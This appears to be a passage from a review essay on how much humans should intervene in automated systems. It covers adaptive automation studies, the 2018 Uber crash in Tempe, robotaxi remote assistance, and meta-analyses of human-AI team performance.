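A system can also infer overload from mistakes, without any sensors. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 people supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions while answering messages and watching a map for icons that moved. In the static condition, a program that identified targets for them came on halfway through the mission for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it came on at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than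 half of the map changes so far.

In the second half of the mission, people noticed 57.8% of the changes with adaptive help, 42.9% with static help and 22.6% with none. They also rated their workload lowest with adaptive help. Parasuraman and colleagues present these results as a benefit of fitting the help to the person.

However, nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the help stayed off in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition, and the results did not change when the researchers excluded the participants who went without it. Adaptation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 15 percentage points. Chance or an unreported difference in procedure is more likely. The experiment provides good evidence that the target-identification program helped, but very weak evidence that adapting it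 to the operator's state improved results further.

*Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment* (Taylor, 2012) found that adaptive automation clearly hurt performance with both kinds of help it tested. Participants operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. They had either a beep that supported the visual search or automation that drove the vehicle, and the help was either constant or changed with the difficulty of the task. Adaptive driving automation also raised workload, while the adaptive beep lowered it.

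The switching in this experiment followed task demands rather than the operator's measured state, so the result does not refute brain-based systems, but it does count against the assumption that help is better whenever it tracks demand. The driving automation relieved people of a physical job, while the hard part was looking. It also seemed to disengage them from the task. Taylor therefore puts much of the emphasis on what kind of work the machine takes over, which cannot be decided from a workload sensor alone.

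### The firefighting robot

Chanel and colleagues asked 18 engineering students to put out forest fires with a simulated robot. In manual mode, the student steered the robot and aimed its water. In autonomous mode, the robot did both itself while the student kept a leaking water tank full. Every ten seconds, the system chose one of the two modes at random. Each student did four missions of up to ten minutes, for a total of 72.

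Chanel and colleagues split the missions at the median score. In the high-scoring half, students put out more fires in manual mode than the robot did in autonomous mode, while in the low-scoring half the robot put out more. The researchers conclude that a system should give control to people who are doing well and take it from people who are struggling.

Part of this pattern comes from sorting the missions by score. The robot runs the same program every time, so much of the variation in scores must come from the person, and missions with good manual driving will tend to fall in the upper half. Still, the human drove better in some missions and the robot in others, so the best degree of intervention can differ between two people, or two missions, with identical equipment.

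The best classifiers used heart signals, eye movements and keystrokes to predict whether a ten-second stretch of data came from a high- or low-scoring mission. They were 74% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not mention keeping each person's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If stretches from the same mission were in both sets, the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise individuals, and would then be less accurate with a new operator.

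The random switching also seems to have made students lose track of which mode the robot was in. In low-scoring missions, they pressed the steering keys more while the robot was driving itself and less when they had to steer. A closed loop that switches often could cause the same confusion, even if it identifies the operator's state correctly each time. Since the modes changed at random, the study does not show whether switching based on these signals would have helped put out more fires.

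### How well physiological signals predict performance

All these systems depend on a stable link between a signal and performance, but findings on that link conflict. Studies of fatigue tend to find that people perform worse when their pupils are smaller, because they are putting in less effort. But studies of workload tend to find that people perform worse when their pupils are larger, because the task has become too hard for extra effort to compensate. A single pupil-size threshold that correctly identifies one problem could therefore give the opposite of the correct result for the other.

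Pütz and colleagues tried to separate the two. Fifty people watched 15 gauges for ten nine-minute blocks and clicked a button whenever a gauge reached its limit. Easy and hard blocks alternated. In the last two blocks, participants could earn a bonus for responding quickly.

Across all ten blocks, larger pupils predicted faster responses (p < .001), but almost entirely because the bonus made people both more engaged and faster. In the first eight blocks, pupil size did not significantly improve the prediction of response times (p = .057), and larger pupils were weakly associated with slower responses. Pupils shrank and people reported less engagement as the session went on, yet their responses did not become significantly slower. A system that increased its help when pupils shrank would have helped operators who were still doing as well as before.

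Hard blocks slowed people down without changing their pupil size, so the sensor would have missed the slowdown. Pütz and colleagues conclude that pupil size can help predict performance, but only if the system also accounts for the task's difficulty and anything else that changes how much effort it takes.

Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, is also hard to interpret. Higher variability went with faster responses in the gauge experiment but with lower scores in the firefighting one. The bonus in the gauge experiment came at the end, when variability had already been rising for over an hour, so the bonus's effect is hard to separate from the effect of time. Even so, a designer could not use the same rule about heart rate variability for both tasks.

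### Who decides when to switch

The alternative is adaptable automation, in which operators decide for themselves when to hand over work. The usual objection, which William Rouse made in 1988, is that an overloaded operator has no attention to spare for managing the automation.

The second experiment by Bailey and colleagues partly supports this. People could press the space bar to have the computer do the tracking for ten seconds. They rated their workload higher (73.5 compared with 60.5) and made 43% larger errors in fuel management than yoked participants, who got the same switches between manual and automatic tracking without having to decide anything. Most people who could choose used the automation only about 7% of the time, although the researchers had told them to use it as much as they needed.

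People who pressed the button more often also did worse at tracking and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the burden of deciding, but people who were already struggling may simply have asked for more help. The ten-second limit must have added to the burden, since anyone who wanted a minute of help had to press the button six times. A fairer test would use a switch that stays on until the operator turns it off.

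Bailey and colleagues compared the brain-controlled group from their first experiment with the button-pressing group from the second. Workload was lower with brain control (58.6 compared with 73.5), but performance did not differ significantly. The main advantage of adaptive over adaptable automation in this study was therefore that people found it less tiring, though even this conclusion is tentative because the two groups came from separate experiments.

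People can sometimes judge their own state well. In the gauge experiment, participants' ratings of their fatigue and engagement changed along with their pupil measurements and were related to their response times, so asking them would have given the system much the same information as the eye tracker did. However, they gave these ratings in quiet moments between blocks, and an operator in the middle of an emergency has no such pause.

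Operators also know things that sensors on their bodies cannot detect. In the 2025 experiment at Oklahoma State University, people wanted less automation when the system kept failing, but a controller that measured only their rising workload would have given them more. Task information can also be useful, and a system can often get it without sensors on the operator. For example, a control system already has a count of its robots, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (April 2026) examines that factor.

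Dehais and colleagues propose a compromise in which the machine takes control only as a last resort. The system would first show operators a measure of their own state so that they could correct it. If that failed, it would suggest handing over some tasks, then change the display to attract their attention, and finally take over if they did not respond. This would preserve the operator's authority in most situations. False alarms would also do little harm, because the system would respond first with a message, not a change of control. However, this is still a proposal, and each step takes time that a fast emergency may not allow.

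### Use outside the laboratory

All the experiments described here took place in laboratories or simulators, mostly with students and in sessions of at most a few hours. In 1996 Byrne and Parasuraman predicted that using physiological signals to control automation might take years of further work. Twenty years later, Aricò and colleagues still found no evidence of such systems in real settings. Industry is interested, and Rauffet's 2021 thesis, *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, lists joint projects with Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Thales. But Rauffet develops the workload monitor on a simulated surveillance task and leaves the long-term relationship between operators and adaptive systems to future research.

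The experiments show some of the practical obstacles. The EEG systems needed wet electrodes and a calibration session for each person. Air traffic controllers talk and move as they work, which distorts the signal, so Aricò's software had to discard some of it. Pütz and colleagues took precautions, few of which a control room would allow. They kept the lighting constant, asked participants to avoid caffeine for four hours and had them remove their eye make-up. They still lost the heart data of five of their 50 participants to transmission errors.

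The closest everyday example is probably the driver-facing camera in some cars. It triggers a warning if the driver looks drowsy or looks away for too long, and a few cars can stop on their own if the driver does not respond. These systems use much cruder categories than overload or mind wandering. Closed eyes and a failure to respond are far easier to detect, and they leave little doubt about what the car should do.

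## Driverless cars with constant supervision or help on request

Most cars that can steer themselves still need someone to watch the road, so some have cameras that face the driver. Under this constant supervision, a driver or safety operator has to notice a problem and take over within seconds. Robotaxi companies increasingly use help on request, in which nobody watches the car all the time and its software contacts a remote assistant when it has low confidence about what to do.

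Nobody seems to have run the same fleet both with constant supervision and with help on request, so the comparison has to rest on a fatal crash, experiments on how fast drivers take over, and what the companies have disclosed about their remote staff.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The operator at the wheel was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

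| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
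| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", now directly ahead, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept treating her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

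Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the system gave no audible alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

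The design left the operator as the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier on the same stretch of road. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in about ten months before the crash, but investigators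 found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

The crash suggests that a company cannot get constant supervision just by assigning it to someone. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency, which grows as automation fails less often. This is the automation conundrum that Endsley described. Because the operator was distracted, the crash is poor evidence about what constant supervision achieves when people do it. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

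After the crash, Uber returned to two operators, installed a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. Because these changes improved both the human supervision and the automated system, later results could not show which improvement mattered more.

### How quickly drivers take over

Even an attentive person needs time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Where drivers had to monitor the road themselves, as in Tempe, the average was 2.14 seconds. That is close to the lower end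 of the NTSB's two to four seconds, so some attentive operators might also have braked too late to stop.

The table shows how much different conditions changed the average within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
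| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, probably because they aren't in a hurry. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so a long takeover time doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have acted sooner. The practice effect is more worrying. As with the simulated failures described earlier, several takeovers in one session can make people look faster than they would be on the road.

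Average takeover times also obscure the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (r = 0.82), so holding a phone probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average delay of 1.33 seconds. The meta-analysis measured only how quickly people took over, so it doesn't show how well they drove afterwards.

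Nearly all of these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. Test drivers whose job is to watch the road should respond faster than a car owner who is reading, so this figure does not justify giving ordinary drivers less time.

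Researchers often test a seven-second warning. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed warning suits everyone, and propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. They also describe a pattern in which results improve as the warning gets longer, then worsen once it is longer than necessary. An intermediate warning would then work best, but the evidence for the decline is thin. Of the 11 experiments whose recommended warnings they list, eight recommended the longest warning tested or an even longer one, so those eight could not have found a decline. Their review also cites studies in which safety levelled off rather than fell at very long warnings. The main argument for a decline is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

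### What a remote assistant may do

A remote assistant also takes seconds to answer, so a car that relied on one to avoid a collision would have the same problem as the car in Tempe. The companies say their software handles emergencies alone and people help only when the car can safely wait for an answer.

Most public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can give only information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

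At Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi fleet, a request works as follows, according to its letter to Markey.

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed without help.
2. The system assigns the request to an available assistant with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The car keeps driving and making decisions in the meantime. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before anyone answers.
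4. Otherwise, the assistant answers a question about the scene or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

Waymo's assistants do not watch cars between requests and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The one exception is that specially trained staff can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, nobody had used this outside training.

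Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can change the car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at up to 10 mph, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to arrive in person.

Motional's robotaxis usually stop or slow to a crawl and send a plan to a remote assistant, who can approve it or propose another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. This is close to the human-in-the-loop arrangement, whereas a Waymo car often continues without an answer. "Remote assistance" therefore covers several degrees of human intervention, which a count of requests would not distinguish.

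### Staffing and delays

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Each week, the cars drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides. For comparison, each operator in the MIT experiments had four vehicles.

These figures put a ceiling on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to about 106 seconds per ride or 11 seconds per mile. The true figures must be lower, because assistants are not busy all the time and some of them deal with collisions and the police. The staffing ratio is too low for every car to be supervised, but it doesn't show how often the cars need advice, which could be anything from a ten-second answer every mile to one every hundred miles.

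The companies also differ in how they protect their staff from overload. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, a shuttle operator, take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary. This is adaptive automation for a whole fleet, based on utilisation, and it doesn't require staff to wear head sensors. None of the companies has published how its rules affect errors.

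*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, expresses concern about connection delays, which average from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo's average delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. May Mobility's worst-case delay is 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has found the corresponding limit for remote advice.

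When staff only give the car advice, transmission delay probably matters much less than the time a person needs to understand the scene. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so removing 100 milliseconds would hardly change it. Transmission delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car, but Tesla did not disclose its delays.

### When the advice is wrong or late

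All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited before following a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way.

That safeguard has limits. In a recent incident, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to an NTSB investigation cited by Markey's office. The office asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence contributed, but offers no evidence of either.

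A simpler problem is that a car requests help when its software is uncertain, which is when it is least able to check the answer. The car can check advice about paths better than advice about what a scene means. Its sensors can detect a cyclist in a proposed path, but if the software can't determine whether the car has to stop for a bus, it has little basis for rejecting a person's confident answer that it doesn't. Requiring a second assistant to confirm the few answers that would let a car pass a bus or enter a closed road might help more than a faster connection.

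Help can also come too late when too many cars request it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left many traffic lights in San Francisco dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. Waymo said afterwards that the surge in requests created a backlog and that slow answers in some cases added to congestion. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it decided to give the cars information about outages so they could proceed more decisively.

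An average staffing ratio is a poor guide to how long cars wait when many ask for help at once. If 300 cars asked at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need two and a half minutes to answer them all. A check that is harmless when one car stops could block a junction when dozens do. The best number of requests may therefore depend on how many other cars are asking, even if the software, the assistant and the type of junction stay the same.

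### Crash comparisons with human drivers

In February 2026, Waymo reported that in 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that a car can be much safer than a typical human driver without constant supervision.

Waymo's safety record reflects the combined effect of its software, its remote assistants and its choice of where and when to drive. Because help was available on all the miles in that record, it can't show how much the assistance contributed. It also doesn't show that Uber should have removed its operators in 2018. Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian for more than four seconds, and without an operator the car would have had even less protection against such errors. Waymo still employs professional drivers to validate its technology. It may be sensible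 to supervise software constantly while it is immature and advise it occasionally once it is mature.

Missy Cummings, who led the MIT vehicle experiments and later advised the US road safety agency, has argued that driverless cars replace some errors by drivers with errors by programmers. Uber's decision to discard the pedestrian's earlier positions is an example. Waymo emphasises in its letter that software does not get distracted, tired or drunk. Judging by the crash figures, Waymo seems to have gained far more from removing drivers' errors than it has lost through new ones. Cummings's point still matters for supervision, because a programming error can affect every car in a fleet on the same day.

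### Why a low rate of requests does not show the best rate

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars receive help. His office sees this as hiding how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding performance, since its cars resolve most of them on their own. It added that requests per mile have fallen as the software improved. May Mobility said such figures can't be compared between companies and could mislead. Several companies also said disclosure would help their competitors.

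The companies are right that a raw count is a poor measure of safety. But Markey also asked for a much better measure, the share of sessions that led to human input that changed the car's plan, and they did not disclose that either. His office has announced legislation that would set standards for remote assistance and require regular reporting.

Counts of disengagements, or switches from automated to manual driving during a test, have similar weaknesses. California has long required companies to report them, but the number depends on where the cars drive and when drivers are supposed to step in. Uber expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. Such a rule lowers the count without making the car better. Software can also fail to detect that it needs help. On the Tempe trip, 19 minutes before the crash, the software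 prompted the operator to take over, then gave no further alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Changes in the mix of requests for help are hard to interpret too. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its software has become better at passing obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

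Even a perfectly measured rate would not show whether more or less help is better. Suppose cars meet 1,000 unclear scenes and misjudge 1% of them when they decide alone. The table uses invented error rates for the assistants and assumes the cars refer scenes at random and always follow the advice.

| Scenes referred to an assistant | Errors if assistants misjudge 0.5% | Errors if assistants misjudge 2% |
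|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 9 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

A company whose cars refer 200 scenes to assistants has the same request rate in both columns, but it should ask more often if its assistants are careful and stop asking if they are hurried. To find out which applies, the company would have to vary how unsure a car must be before it asks for help, and compare errors and delays in similar scenes. Waymo logs every interaction with its assistants, so it probably has much of the data it would need, but none of the seven companies' letters includes such a comparison.

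The rate of help requests that works best for today's passengers may be too low in the long run. Motional uses human-reviewed plans as training data so that its cars need less help later. A request that barely improves one trip could still be worth making if the answer helps the whole fleet handle similar situations.

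## Hundreds of experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

We lack a comparison of robotaxis with and without human help, but researchers have run hundreds of such experiments on smaller tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or identifying birds. One group has pooled the results twice, in 2024 and in October 2026.

### Two baselines and a common scale

Both reviews compare the pair with the person alone (augmentation) and with whichever of the two is better alone (synergy). In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. That is a large augmentation but no synergy, because the AI was more accurate without the person.

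To combine experiments that measure different things, the reviews convert each result to an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation,

with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If people working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 means that pairs average about 76. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The scale has no units, so a medium gain in speed and a medium gain in accuracy look the same, even if only one of them is worth having.

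### The 2024 review

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. These described 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes.

| | Pair against person alone | Pair against AI alone | Pair against the better of the two |
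|---|---|---|---|
| All 370 effect sizes | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone (121) | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| AI stronger alone (249) | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |

(Where the person is stronger, the first and last columns make the same comparison, and their figures differ only because they come from separate statistical models.)

On average, pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. The middle column is the most direct evidence for someone deciding whether to involve a person in an autonomous system. Its overall average of 0.30 is not significantly different from zero (p = .072), but it combines a very large gain where the person was stronger with a clear loss where the AI was stronger.

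People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiment on hotel reviews also asked people to identify birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. On that task, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, in which a weak decision-maker takes good advice only some of the time and so ends up somewhere between their own accuracy and the AI's.

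People can still achieve synergy with a stronger AI if they are right in enough of the cases where it is wrong, and recognise those cases. This is the same condition as in the break-even calculation at the start. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines medical settings, including four in which the AI was stronger and there was no synergy. In all four, the AI's advice corrected people's errors, but people did not adequately correct the AI's.

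The overall −0.23 also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in only half, a simple average of −0.54 and 0.46 would be −0.04, close to zero. As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner in more experiments, so the average could fall even if people become no worse at working with it.

The mix of tasks may also explain a change over time. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, the 2024 review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022–23. The synergy estimates were −0.56 for 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. This rise is not good evidence that people had learned to collaborate better, though Vaccaro's group saw it as a possible sign of progress. Between 2020 and 2022, the pairs' advantage over people alone hardly changed (0.64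 and 0.58), while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82, as one would expect if the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to the people.

### The 2026 follow-up by AI agents

Most of the systems in the 2024 review predate today's generative AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that the review's figures may not apply to current systems. They also cite a trial that found the same pattern with a language model. Doctors had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

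In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI. They fixed the rules in advance, and AI agents then did nearly all the work.

1. A search agent started from 1,759 records and followed citations backwards and forwards from every paper that qualified, which expanded the list to 15,495.
2. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
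3. A reviewing agent read those papers in full where it could find a copy, and accepted 420.
4. An extracting agent recorded the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants, which gave 1,955 effect sizes.
5. An auditing agent, built on a model from a different company, rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers at each of the last three steps.

The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. But 30 papers is a small sample. If one paper in ten contained an error, even a perfect auditor would have about a 5% chance of finding none. The researchers also checked another 30 papers themselves at each step as a "sanity check". The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the results will change as new studies appear.

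| | 2024 review | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The two reviews agree closely even though they share almost no studies. The second row of the new review is based on only 54 of its 451 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant (p = .004).

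The augmentation figure may be too high. In both reviews, gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they find a benefit. The synergy results showed no clear sign of this bias.

### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both work on the whole problem. They could instead handle different parts of it. The 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance:

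- Physical therapists gave feedback on particular features of a patient's movements, and the AI used it to make the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI sorted images and passed some to a person, a method that the next section covers. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries that people then edited. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote by themselves.

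The average synergy was 0.22, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better augmentation (p = .005) and better synergy (p = .031), though synergy could improve and still be negative.

The second finding is encouraging but preliminary. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for testing many factors, so a p-value of .031 could easily arise by chance. Researchers may also divide the work mainly when a task splits easily into parts that suit each partner. Such findings can be unstable. For example, explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026. If the result holds, it would be useful to designers, who can change which parts of a job a person does without asking for more or less human effort overall.

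### What the averages show about the degree of intervention

The three conditions in these experiments correspond roughly to no human involvement, some involvement and full manual work. If performance peaked at an intermediate level of involvement, we would expect synergy near that level, so the average shortfall might look like evidence that no such peak exists.

It is weak evidence, because most experiments test only one arrangement between the person working alone and the AI working alone, in which the AI advises and the person decides. A person with less power, or one who saw only a tenth of the cases, might have improved on the AI. The experiments compare having a person with not having one, so they cannot show how performance changes as the person's involvement increases. For the same reason, a pair that achieves synergy may still involve the person too much or too little.

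The averages are also a poor guide to any particular system. Chance in choosing participants accounts for only about 2% of the variation between the synergy results in the 2024 review, and about 6% in the 2026 one. The rest reflects real differences between tasks, people, AI systems and methods. Of 315 comparisons in the 2024 review that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the person and AI together did better than either alone in 140, or 44%, although the average would lead a designer to expect pairing to fail.

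Most of the tasks were also short. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers covered by the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. People in such a study can hardly learn when the AI is unreliable. They also have no time to lose their own skills, as Bainbridge feared operators would, so human–AI teams could do better or worse in a longer study.

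### The case for better-designed collaboration

Berger and colleagues think the lack of feedback in most studies makes synergy look harder to achieve than it is. In studies where the AI explained its answers, average synergy was 0.30 if participants also learned the correct answers and −0.31 if they did not. Explanations may help only if people can find out whether to believe them. However, only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned only some participants to receive it. The range of uncertainty around the positive estimate was also wide and included zero.

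Conversation may help too, since it lets people question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They worked first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 71% alone, and people who worked with it did better than that. They gained about 24 percentage points over working alone, after allowing for question difficulty. People who worked with the weaker model, which scored 39% alone, gained about 16 points.

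People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. In a second dataset, where people saw the AI's advice and explanation but could not reply, they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with the AI. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew or needed to know tended to do better with it. How much to involve a person may therefore depend on a skill that ordinary tests of expertise don't measure.

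Some results of this kind may have a less hopeful explanation. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had beaten both the model and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things the model does not. GPT-4o is from 2024, and people might add much less to a current model's performance on the same questions.

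The best evidence against that worry is an experiment in which people improved on an AI that was far better than they were. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a ten-by-ten map. At each step, an AI scores the burning squares from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the player chooses one to put out from those whose scores are close enough to the best.

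A number ε sets how close is close enough. Suppose four squares score 1, 0.95, 0.75 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the player can choose between the first two, and with ε = 0.3 among the first three. With ε = 1, all four are available and the player has full control. With ε = 0, the AI in effect makes the choice. (The program also adds a little randomness to the scores, so that the choices on offer change smoothly with ε.)

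The researchers tested values across the whole range. Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12, where they scored 29.65% better than players with full control and 2.31% better than the AI alone (p = .01). Unlike the experiments in the two reviews, this one shows how performance changes with the amount of human control. Performance was highest with a little human control and fell well below the AI's when people had full control, so the optimum was close to the no-human end but not at it.

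The gain over the AI is small, and picking the best setting after seeing the results tends to overstate it slightly. The experiment also used only one simple game, with an AI that the researchers trained for it. The player acted at every step in all conditions, so the experiment varied how much power people had rather than how often they intervened. A better AI would probably move the peak even closer to zero, or remove it.

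Players don't have to judge when to trust the AI, which seems to be where most pairs fail, because the design stops them from choosing options the AI rates as poor. In an earlier image-classification experiment, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), members of the same group found that people did better when they had to choose from the system's shortlist than when they could override it. However, people can't correct the system when the right answer is missing from the list. Straitouri and colleagues used the same ε throughout the game, and suggest that varying it with the situation might work even better.

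## Medical images and the choice of which cases a doctor reads

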